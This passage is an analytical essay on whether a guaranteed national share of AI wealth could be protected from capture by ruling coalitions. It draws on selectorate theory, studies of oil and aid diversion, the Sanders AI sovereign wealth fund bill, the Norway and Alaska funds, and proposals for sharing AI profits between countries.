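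Of the 70 estimates that Clarke and Stone recalculated, 28 lost statistical significance and another five were significant with the opposite sign. The book reported that people live nearly 13.5 years longer under the largest coalitions than under the smallest. Clarke and Stone found that this figure was more than four times too high. The correction strengthened a few results, including those for trade and measles immunisation. But the results that weakened most were among those the book presented as most important, such as the results for civil liberties and economic growth.

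The founders, Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008), replied in the same journal with *Retesting Selectorate Theory*. They accepted the criticism of the technique but not the conclusion that W fails to predict what governments provide. They retested the theory without the technique, controlling for the elements of democracy that aren't part of W. Coalition size had the predicted effect, at a statistically significant level, on 28 of 31 public goods and private benefits. It also explained more of the variation than the other elements of democracy did for 25 of the 31.

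The two sides were asking slightly different questions. Controlling for the whole democracy score is a harsh test if a large coalition is one of the main things that makes a country democratic. Controlling only for the rest of democracy is fairer to the theory, but it depends on separating W cleanly from the other parts of the same ratings. Counting how many of the 31 results succeed doesn't help much with that separation, since any fault in their shared measure of W would affect them all.

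The broader pattern is much less disputed. *Political Life Cycles*, by Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, cites Lake and Baum (2001) and Deacon (2009) among the studies that found that more democratic governments devote proportionately more to public goods and less to benefits for key supporters. But comparing democracies with dictatorships can't show whether the difference comes from the number of essential supporters or from a free press and fair elections.

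If coalition size itself matters most, a dictator who must satisfy a party congress of 2,000 people should find shared AI wealth more attractive than one who depends on 20 officers. If elections and a free press matter more, the two dictators might behave much the same.

Melnick and colleagues used a newer measure of coalition size to study 165 countries from 1970 to 2019, mainly to learn how rulers change in office. New rulers don't yet know which supporters they can trust, so they replace some of them. Fidel Castro dismissed two of his original 21 ministers within a year and four more in the next. As the remaining supporters come to need less to stay loyal, the ruler can provide less and shift what is still provided towards private rewards.

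The data fit this prediction, but the effect is small. Between a ruler's first and tenth year, the total benefits a government provided fell by about 0.13 standard deviations, a measure of how much the figures typically vary. Moving from a fairly small coalition to a fairly large one raised them by about one standard deviation. For public goods alone, the effect of time in office was about 0.1 standard deviations and the effect of coalition size about 0.4. So an established autocrat may find private AI gains somewhat more attractive than a new one does, but the type of government seems to matter much more than the ruler's time in office.

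The study measured private goods by experts' ratings of public-sector corruption, and public goods by how equally political groups could use public services. A country could therefore score well on public goods by giving everyone equally poor services. Melnick and colleagues also looked at actual spending on health, education and defence. It changed in the predicted direction over a ruler's time in office, but the changes were not statistically significant. The researchers argue that spending is a poor measure because a large education budget may pay for badly built schools and the foreign degrees of officials' children.

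Melnick and colleagues also got similar results when they used an ordinary democracy score instead of coalition size. This makes the pattern more credible, but it raises Clarke and Stone's problem again, because we can't tell from the study whether coalition size or democracy is responsible.

### Where the evidence agrees

The studies of oil and aid suggest that people with political power take some of the money their governments control. The effect is clearest where few institutions can check them, since oil windfalls reached accounts in tax havens from autocracies but not other countries. This fits the tests of selectorate theory, at least in their weaker form, in which governments answering to more people provide more public goods and allow less corruption.

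It is less clear why they take it. In selectorate theory, private goods keep a ruler in office by keeping supporters loyal. The increase in haven deposits before elections looks more like personal insurance, since a ruler trying to buy support would presumably spend the money instead of hiding it. But a supporter, such as a general, might also deposit his reward in a haven, and the bank data don't show whether the money belongs to rulers or their supporters.

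The two explanations differ on what would persuade a ruler to accept a protected national share. If the ruler mainly wants savings in case of exile, a private payment to the ruler alone might be enough. But if the ruler needs to keep 100 supporters loyal, the payment would have to cover them as well.

Only the civil conflict study compares a peaceful share with a fight for the whole prize, which is close to the choice between a guaranteed share of AI wealth and a contest for dominance. It supports the idea that small groups take more risks for private gains, although its groups were large compared with a ruling circle and mostly outside government. None of the studies includes a case of a ruler turning down a large shared gain for a chance at a private one. The break-even probabilities of 21% and 71% in the selectorate example are therefore still illustrations, and could be far too high or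 too low for any real government.

### How far AI resembles oil

Oil is easy to capture partly because governments already control it. National oil companies control about three-quarters of the world's oil production, and even where a foreign company runs the field, the government typically receives about half of any extra income. Governments control only about a quarter of mineral extraction. When Andersen and colleagues repeated their analysis for minerals, they found some effect for copper but none for aluminium or for minerals as a whole. They also found none for goods such as rice, wool and rubber, which governments rarely control.

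If officials divert a fixed fraction of what the state controls, the oil estimate implies that the fraction is roughly a fifth (15% of a windfall diverted, with 75% of oil under state control). In an industry that was only a quarter state-controlled, officials would then divert about 5% of a windfall, which might be too little to detect. This is very rough, since the 75% is a world figure and autocracies may control more of their oil.

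By this standard, AI resembles different resources in different countries. In the United States, private shareholders own most of the leading companies, so AI profits there look more like mineral or farm income. The United States also isn't an autocracy, and oil-rich countries that weren't autocracies showed no diversion. Humain and G42 look much more like national oil companies, because rulers or their relatives are in charge and there is no elected parliament to question them.

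AI hardware is convenient for rulers in some of the same ways as oil. A data centre stays in one place, soldiers can guard it, and officials can see roughly how much electricity it uses. Data centre contracts can also be as secret as oil contracts. Andersen and colleagues cite an account in which the French company Elf paid political leaders in four African countries 20 to 60 cents for every barrel it produced there. An AI company could arrange a similar payment for every chip it installed.

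But an oil field can produce for decades, while AI chips lose much of their value within a few years as better ones appear. A ruler who seized a data centre would soon need new chips from the few foreign companies that can make them, and those companies or their governments might refuse to sell. Outright seizure is therefore less attractive for data centres than for oil fields. The need for new chips is less of an obstacle to a ruler who pays for them and quietly takes a cut.

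Oil is a poor comparison for software because nobody can copy a barrel of oil. A country with oil keeps its income even when its neighbours know how to drill, but the owner of an AI model may have only a few months before others release a similar one.

Even if software were cheap, AI income might still be hard to share. If free models led people to use much more computing, the price of computing might rise. That would shift rents towards the owners of data centres and power stations, the parts of AI that most resemble oil.

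Civil conflict is a weaker comparison for AI than oil income is. Mayoral and Ray found that oil in a group's own homeland predicted its conflicts better than oil elsewhere in the country did, because a group can claim local oil and hope to keep it. A region that broke away with a data centre would have ageing chips and probably no supplier of new ones. The people best placed to capture AI gains are more likely to be in the capital, or on the board of a company, than in a remote province.

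Studies of oil and aid also can't show how a ruler would behave if AI ended the need for other people, which is what Drago and Laine fear in *The Intelligence Curse*. Even the richest oil state has needed people willing to serve in its army.

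## Whether a national share can be protected from capture

If a country of 10 million people receives $10 billion a year as its guaranteed share of AI wealth, that could mean $1,000 a year for every citizen or $100 million a year for each member of a ruling coalition of 100. How the money is divided depends on the form in which the share arrives and on who can change the rules later.

### Four forms of share

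The simplest form of national share is a payment into the treasury. The ruler and the finance minister can divert it through overpriced contracts or a secret budget for the security services, so it suits a small coalition very well. In the square-root example, a share that the ruler could spend freely was as attractive to a coalition of 100 as to one of a million. A leader with 5 million supporters would like it too, since the money can go on whatever mix of tax cuts and services they want. In cash, though, it comes to at most $2,000 per supporter.

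Whoever pays the share could instead earmark it for public services, but this would protect it only partly, because the government could cut its own spending on those services. If a government spends $100 million of its own money on schools and receives $60 million earmarked for them, it can cut its own spending to $40 million. The schools still have $100 million, and every earmarked dollar has gone to a school, but the government now has $60 million to give to supporters. It can free no more than it was already spending. If it received $150 million for schools, it could free only $100 million, and the schools would end up with $50 million more than before.

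The usual remedy is to require the government to keep up its own spending, which would give the schools $160 million. How well this works depends on the baseline set for that spending, because nobody can observe what the government would have spent without the share. Suppose its school budget would have grown by 5% a year, from $100 million to about $163 million after ten years. A government that kept its own spending at $100 million and added the $60 million would by then be spending slightly less on schools than it would have without the share.

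Earmarking therefore protects a share best where the government was already spending little on services. A small coalition also has the least to gain from the share there, as in the square-root example.

Direct payments to citizens are harder to divert quietly, since people who expect $1,000 and get $600 will notice. The main danger is whoever keeps the list of recipients. If a tenth of the 10 million names were fake, the people who invented them would collect $1 billion a year, enough to give 100 supporters $10 million each. A government could also leave a disloyal province off the list, or cut pensions by as much as the payments added. Honest payments are worth almost nothing to a coalition of 100, whose members would get $1,000 each instead of a possible $100 million. In a coalition of 5 million, each member would still get half of the possible $2,000.

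The last form is company shares with votes. The dividends are ordinary money, but whoever casts the votes can help choose directors, who may steer jobs and contracts to allies without any money going missing from the accounts. A ruler who cast the votes could find this form attractive even if every citizen received an equal dividend. If citizens held the votes individually, the coalition would gain little. But someone with one vote in 10 million has little reason to study the company, so fund managers would probably vote on most people's behalf.

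| Form of share | Who could divert it | Appeal to a coalition of 100 | Appeal to a coalition of 5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash to the treasury | Ruler and finance ministry | Very high: up to $100 million each | High: up to $2,000 each |
| Earmarked services | Ministries that already pay for those services, and their contractors | Low, unless there is existing spending to free | High: members use the services |
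| Direct payments | Whoever keeps the list or can cut the payment | Very low: $1,000 each | High: $1,000 each |
| Shares with votes | Whoever casts the votes | High if the ruler casts them, otherwise low | Moderate: mainly the dividends |

### The Sanders bill

The most detailed American proposal, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, combines several of these forms. (A sovereign wealth fund is an investment fund that a government owns.) Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the bill on 18 June 2026. It would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on companies with more than $200 million in annual revenue from AI models, AI data centres, AI hardware or advanced robotics.

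A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million and give them to the fund. The existing owners would keep their shares but would own half of the company instead of all of it. If the company later issued more shares, it would owe the fund an equal number. Companies that also have other businesses would have 90 days to separate the AI part, so Amazon could not keep its AI data centres and its online shop in one company.

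According to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, the fund would initially be worth an estimated $7 trillion, and a 5% annual payout could give everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for each of roughly 340 million Americans.

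The payment itself is much less certain. The bill authorises Congress to spend 5% of the fund each year, but nobody would receive anything until Congress voted to spend the money. Congress could also choose between direct payments and services such as health care. If it chose health care, it could then cut its existing health spending, as in the school example.

It's also unclear where the cash for the payout would come from. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund could not sell its shares and that Sanders expects company dividends to cover the payout. He acknowledged that many AI firms are not yet profitable. If the companies paid out 1% of their value each year, roughly typical of large American companies, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $200 a person.

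Sanders's office says that if the companies lost value, they would bear the losses rather than the government. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but the $1,000 payment would not be guaranteed. It would fall to $500 if the fund lost half its value.

Sanders wants the public to have control as well as income. With half of the votes, the fund could block any proposal that needed a majority, and could pass one with the help of a single small shareholder. Seven commissioners would cast these votes and manage the fund. The president would appoint them with the Senate's consent, choosing four from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and three from lists by the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to the same party. Commissioners could not own stock in the AI companies, could not work for those companies for five years after leaving the fund, and would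 have to publish their votes every quarter.

These rules would make it quite hard for a commissioner to get rich from the job, but they would do less to prevent political favours. The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and it could defend almost any decision by citing one of these goals. It would also fill as many board seats as its shares allowed. If the law covered 40 companies with ten directors each, the commission could fill about 200 seats, and the conflict-of-interest rules for commissioners don't apply to the people it would appoint.

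A more serious problem arose on 29 June, eleven days after Sanders introduced the bill, when the Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down the limits on the president's power to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission. The bill would protect its commissioners with the same words, allowing the president to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the ruling probably also removes protection from other commissions that wield executive power, for example by issuing regulations or suing companies.

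The AI commission would vote shares, which is a different activity, so a court might treat it differently. On the same day, the justices upheld similar protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, because of its distinct history. But if the president could dismiss commissioners at will, one person would have great influence over half the votes in every large American AI company. On the personal-command view, this could matter far more than the $1,000 payments.

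The same analysis describes safeguards Congress could use for commissions in general that don't depend on protecting members from dismissal. One is a supermajority rule. If the AI commission needed five of seven votes to act, and no party could hold more than four seats, at least one member from outside the largest party would have to agree. The president could dismiss that member, but a high quorum would then stop the others from acting until the Senate confirmed a replacement. Under these rules, however, the commission might often be unable to act.

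The idea is popular, as one would expect if direct payments appeal to large coalitions. *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026) cites a June survey in which about seven in ten Americans supported making AI companies transfer half of their stock to such a fund. But Roll Call thought the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists no action after its referral to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

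### Stakes that companies would give away

AI companies have proposed much smaller transfers. In April 2026, OpenAI described a "Public Wealth Fund" of donated shares that would pay returns "directly to citizens", according to Semafor's *Inside Altman’s pitch on government AI stake*. The fund would invest both in leading AI developers and in companies that use AI (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In July, Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) cited a report that OpenAI might give the government 5% of the company and hoped other AI developers would do the same. The talks were very preliminary.

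Sanders's $7 trillion is half the value of the companies his bill would cover. If they each gave up 5% instead, the fund would start with $700 billion, and a 5% payout would come to about $100 a person.

A 5% stake would give the government little control over a company, but it could affect how the government uses the control it already has over model releases. Axios points out that a decision like June's order to withdraw two Anthropic models would then change the value of the government's own shares. Suppose delaying a model cut 5% from the value of a $3 trillion company. The government would lose $3 billion on paper if it owned 2% of the company, and $75 billion if it owned half.

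Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes a similar objection to Sanders's plan. In *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, Leddy quotes his warning that a government can't stay neutral toward AI companies it buys from, taxes and investigates if it also owns part of them. Sanders's plan partly answers this by legally allowing the fund's directors to put public safety ahead of profit, which a government with a purely financial stake would have no instruction to do. Officials outside the commission who were counting on the money would still have a conflict of interest.

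President Trump also likes the idea of a public stake. In June, he told reporters about plans under which "the American public essentially becomes a partner". He also said that people would like AI better if they benefited from it. A leader who needs millions of votes has much more reason to care about that than a ruler who needs a hundred supporters.

Where the shares would go matters more than the word "partner". *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares in Trump Accounts, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund. Under the Trump Accounts scheme, the government invests $1,000 in an index fund for each American child born from 2025 to 2028, according to Fox Business' *Bessent unveils 'Trump account' details, announces philanthropic challenge*.

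Each account is in the child's name, so a later government would find it politically and legally harder to take the money than to redirect a government fund. But the automatic payment leaves out everyone born before 2025. The accounts can hold only index funds, and Mahoning Matters' *Scott Bessent weighs major change to Trump Account rules* reports that Congress would probably have to change the law to let them hold donated shares in single companies.

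As of July, the White House had released no details of any plan, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). The best guide to how it might manage AI stakes is how it manages its existing stakes in other industries. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*, counts 30 deals across at least four agencies and finds no complete official list.

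The largest of these holdings is a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel. The government has no seat on Intel's board and has agreed to vote with the board on most matters, so it has a claim to income but very little formal control. But this arrangement hasn't separated the income from the politicians in office. The stake's value rose from $8.9 billion to $42 billion, a gain of almost $100 for every American that appears in no budget document. Schena notes that income from such holdings goes back to the government with no set use.

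Poor records would make misuse of the money harder to detect, though they don't prove that anyone has misused it. Roytburg also reports that accounts in Trump's name began buying Intel shares months after the government's investment had raised the price. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House again points to the trust that holds his assets. The Sanders bill would bar commissioners, but not the president, from owning AI stock.

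### What has bound Norway and Alaska

Supporters of a public AI fund often point to Norway and Alaska, whose funds have lasted for decades. DeHaven objects that both were built on resources the government already owned or controlled, whereas Sanders would take shares from private owners. This difference matters to whether the tax is fair and would survive in court, but once a fund exists, the temptation to raid it is much the same however it got its assets.

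Norway puts its oil income into a fund that the central bank manages. Since 2001, governments have followed a rule that they should, over time, spend only the fund's expected return, which they first estimated at 4% a year and lowered to 3% in 2017. The rule is a political guideline that allows more spending in bad years, and the government exceeded 3% during the pandemic in 2020. Governments could have spent far more, but they have mostly kept to the rule.

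Norway's oil fund pays into the ordinary budget rather than paying citizens a dividend. Budget money is the easiest form for a ruler to capture, so the protection comes from oversight and investment rules rather than the form of the share. Parliament has to approve each withdrawal, and voters and journalists can see where the money goes. The fund also invests only abroad and generally holds no more than 10% of any listed company, so a minister can't use it to rescue a friend's business at home. These rules separate income from control unusually well, but they have been tested only in a country where institutions were strong before the oil arrived.

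Alaska protects the principal of its Permanent Fund more strongly than the annual dividend it pays residents. The state constitution has required Alaska since 1976 to put at least a quarter of its oil royalties into the fund, and it forbids the legislature from spending the principal. An ordinary law sets the dividend, using a formula based on the fund's earnings.

In 2016, with oil prices low and the state running a large deficit, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, so each resident received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the dividend needs an annual vote of the legislature, regardless of the formula. In 2018, the legislature began using the fund's earnings to pay for the general budget as well, so dividends now compete with schools and police for the same money.

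Mike Dunleavy won the governorship that November after promising full dividends, but the legislature has not paid the full formula amount since. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022, $1,000 in 2025 and, according to Schena, $1,200 in 2026.

Most of the money went to public services that residents use, and Alaska has no state income tax, so this wasn't private capture. But it shows that even in a democracy, politicians can halve a visible payment to every voter in a single year if they can change it by an ordinary vote. The constitutional rule has protected the principal for fifty years. The Sanders payout is more like the dividend than the principal, because Congress could reduce it to nothing by not voting for it.

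| Arrangement | Who decides where the income goes | Who casts the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | Congress, every year | Commissioners whom the president appoints |
| OpenAI's proposed fund | Meant to go directly to citizens | Not settled |
| AI shares in Trump Accounts | The child who owns the account, from adulthood | Probably fund managers |
| Stake like the one in Intel | The federal government, with no set use | The government, mostly following the company's board |
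| Norway's fund | Parliament | The central bank's managers, with small stakes |
| Alaska's fund | The legislature, every year | The fund's managers |

### Shares between countries

The American proposals would pay only Americans. The Sanders bill would also shrink some other countries' existing shares in AI. Norway's fund owns a little over 1% of the chip designer Nvidia, and if Nvidia had to double its number of shares, the fund's stake would fall to a little over 0.5%. A country that holds its share of AI wealth as foreign stock depends on the company's home government.

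In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute published the Windfall Clause, an early proposal for sharing AI profits worldwide. An AI company would promise in advance to donate part of any enormous profits. In their illustrative schedule, the company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of the world economy, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% of profits above 10%.

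Suppose the world economy is $100 trillion and a company earns $2 trillion. It would owe nothing on the first $100 billion, $9 billion on the next $900 billion, and $200 billion on the last $1 trillion. The total of $209 billion would be about $26 per person worldwide.

The plan's main attraction is that the promise costs little to make while such profits seem unlikely. The difficulty is getting companies to sign it and then keep it. No leading AI company has publicly signed a Windfall Clause. OpenAI made a related commitment to cap investors' returns and give the excess to its non-profit parent, but in 2025 it removed the cap and gave the non-profit about a quarter of the shares instead. That stake may be very valuable, but OpenAI was still able to renegotiate its promise as large profits began to look more likely.

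Later international schemes have been far smaller. In February 2026, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries build AI skills and computing capacity. The fund would rely on voluntary contributions and amount to less than a dollar for each person in those countries.

A country could instead tax foreign AI companies itself. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, uses a computer model to study which taxes would work. The model compares a country whose AI is owned domestically, as in the United States, with one (roughly Britain) that pays foreign owners a licence fee equal to about an eighth of its output. Unless the second country taxes this fee well, foreigners gradually use it to buy up the economy and end up owning about 70% of its capital, or almost all of it if the fee grows as AI does more of the work.

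An ordinary corporate tax raises little from the fee. Suppose an American AI company charges British customers £10 billion a year through a British subsidiary, which spends £2 billion on local costs and pays its American parent £7.8 billion to use the model. A 25% tax on the remaining £200 million of profit raises only £50 million, while a 10% levy on British sales would raise £1 billion. Wossnig finds that only taxes of this general kind, which apply to the payment before it leaves the country, capture much of the gain. A wealth tax on residents can't capture it because the owners live elsewhere.

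Wossnig also finds that taxes on computing or tokens largely miss the fee, which seems to contradict the case for token taxes. The disagreement may be mostly about definitions, because Irwin and colleagues' token tax depends on what customers pay and so would work much like a levy on sales.

The model compares policies under particular assumptions and isn't a forecast. It leaves out retaliation. Canada dropped a similar tax on digital services in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it, and smaller countries would presumably find it even harder to resist such pressure. If the levy succeeded, the money would reach the treasury as cash, the form a small ruling coalition can capture most easily, and although the simulated state can use its revenue to pay everyone a basic income, a real ruler might not.

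### The price of protection

The better a share is protected from the ruling coalition, the less a small coalition gains by accepting it. The original square-root example, with a $5.5 billion share and an $11 billion prize, shows how steep this trade-off could be. Suppose that coalition members capture part of the share and divide it equally, and the rest pays for public goods.

| Part of the share that leaks | Break-even, coalition of 100 | Break-even, coalition of 1,000,000 |
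|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 71% |
| 1% | 28% | 71% |
| 7.5% | 39% | 69% |
| 50% | 63% | 52% |
| 91% | 71% | 23% |

The first small leak changes the small coalition's incentives the most. If 7.5% of the share leaks, about the rate at which World Bank aid seems to have reached tax havens, that coalition's break-even probability rises from 21% to 39%, while the country loses only 7.5% of its public goods. A large coalition prefers the fully protected share, because each of its million members would gain very little from the leaked money.

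A government that wants a small elite to accept an agreement might therefore tolerate some theft, or openly offer the elite a payment. Either is less promising than the table suggests, because the supporters in the example start with no private income. Theft of 7.5% gives each of the 100 supporters about $4.1 million, which adds only about a tenth as much utility for someone who already has $100 million as for someone with nothing. It would also be hard to hold theft at 7.5% once officials knew that the payers would overlook it.

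A small coalition might accept a well-protected share anyway if it expected to weaken the protection later. Alaska's dividend shows how easily this can happen when the rule is an ordinary law, and a dictator would face fewer obstacles than Alaska's governor did. The countries or companies funding the share could threaten to stop paying if the ruler broke the rules, but then citizens would lose their schools or their $1,000, while the ruler would lose only what he was stealing. If the funders weren't willing to let citizens lose those benefits, the ruler could ignore the threat.
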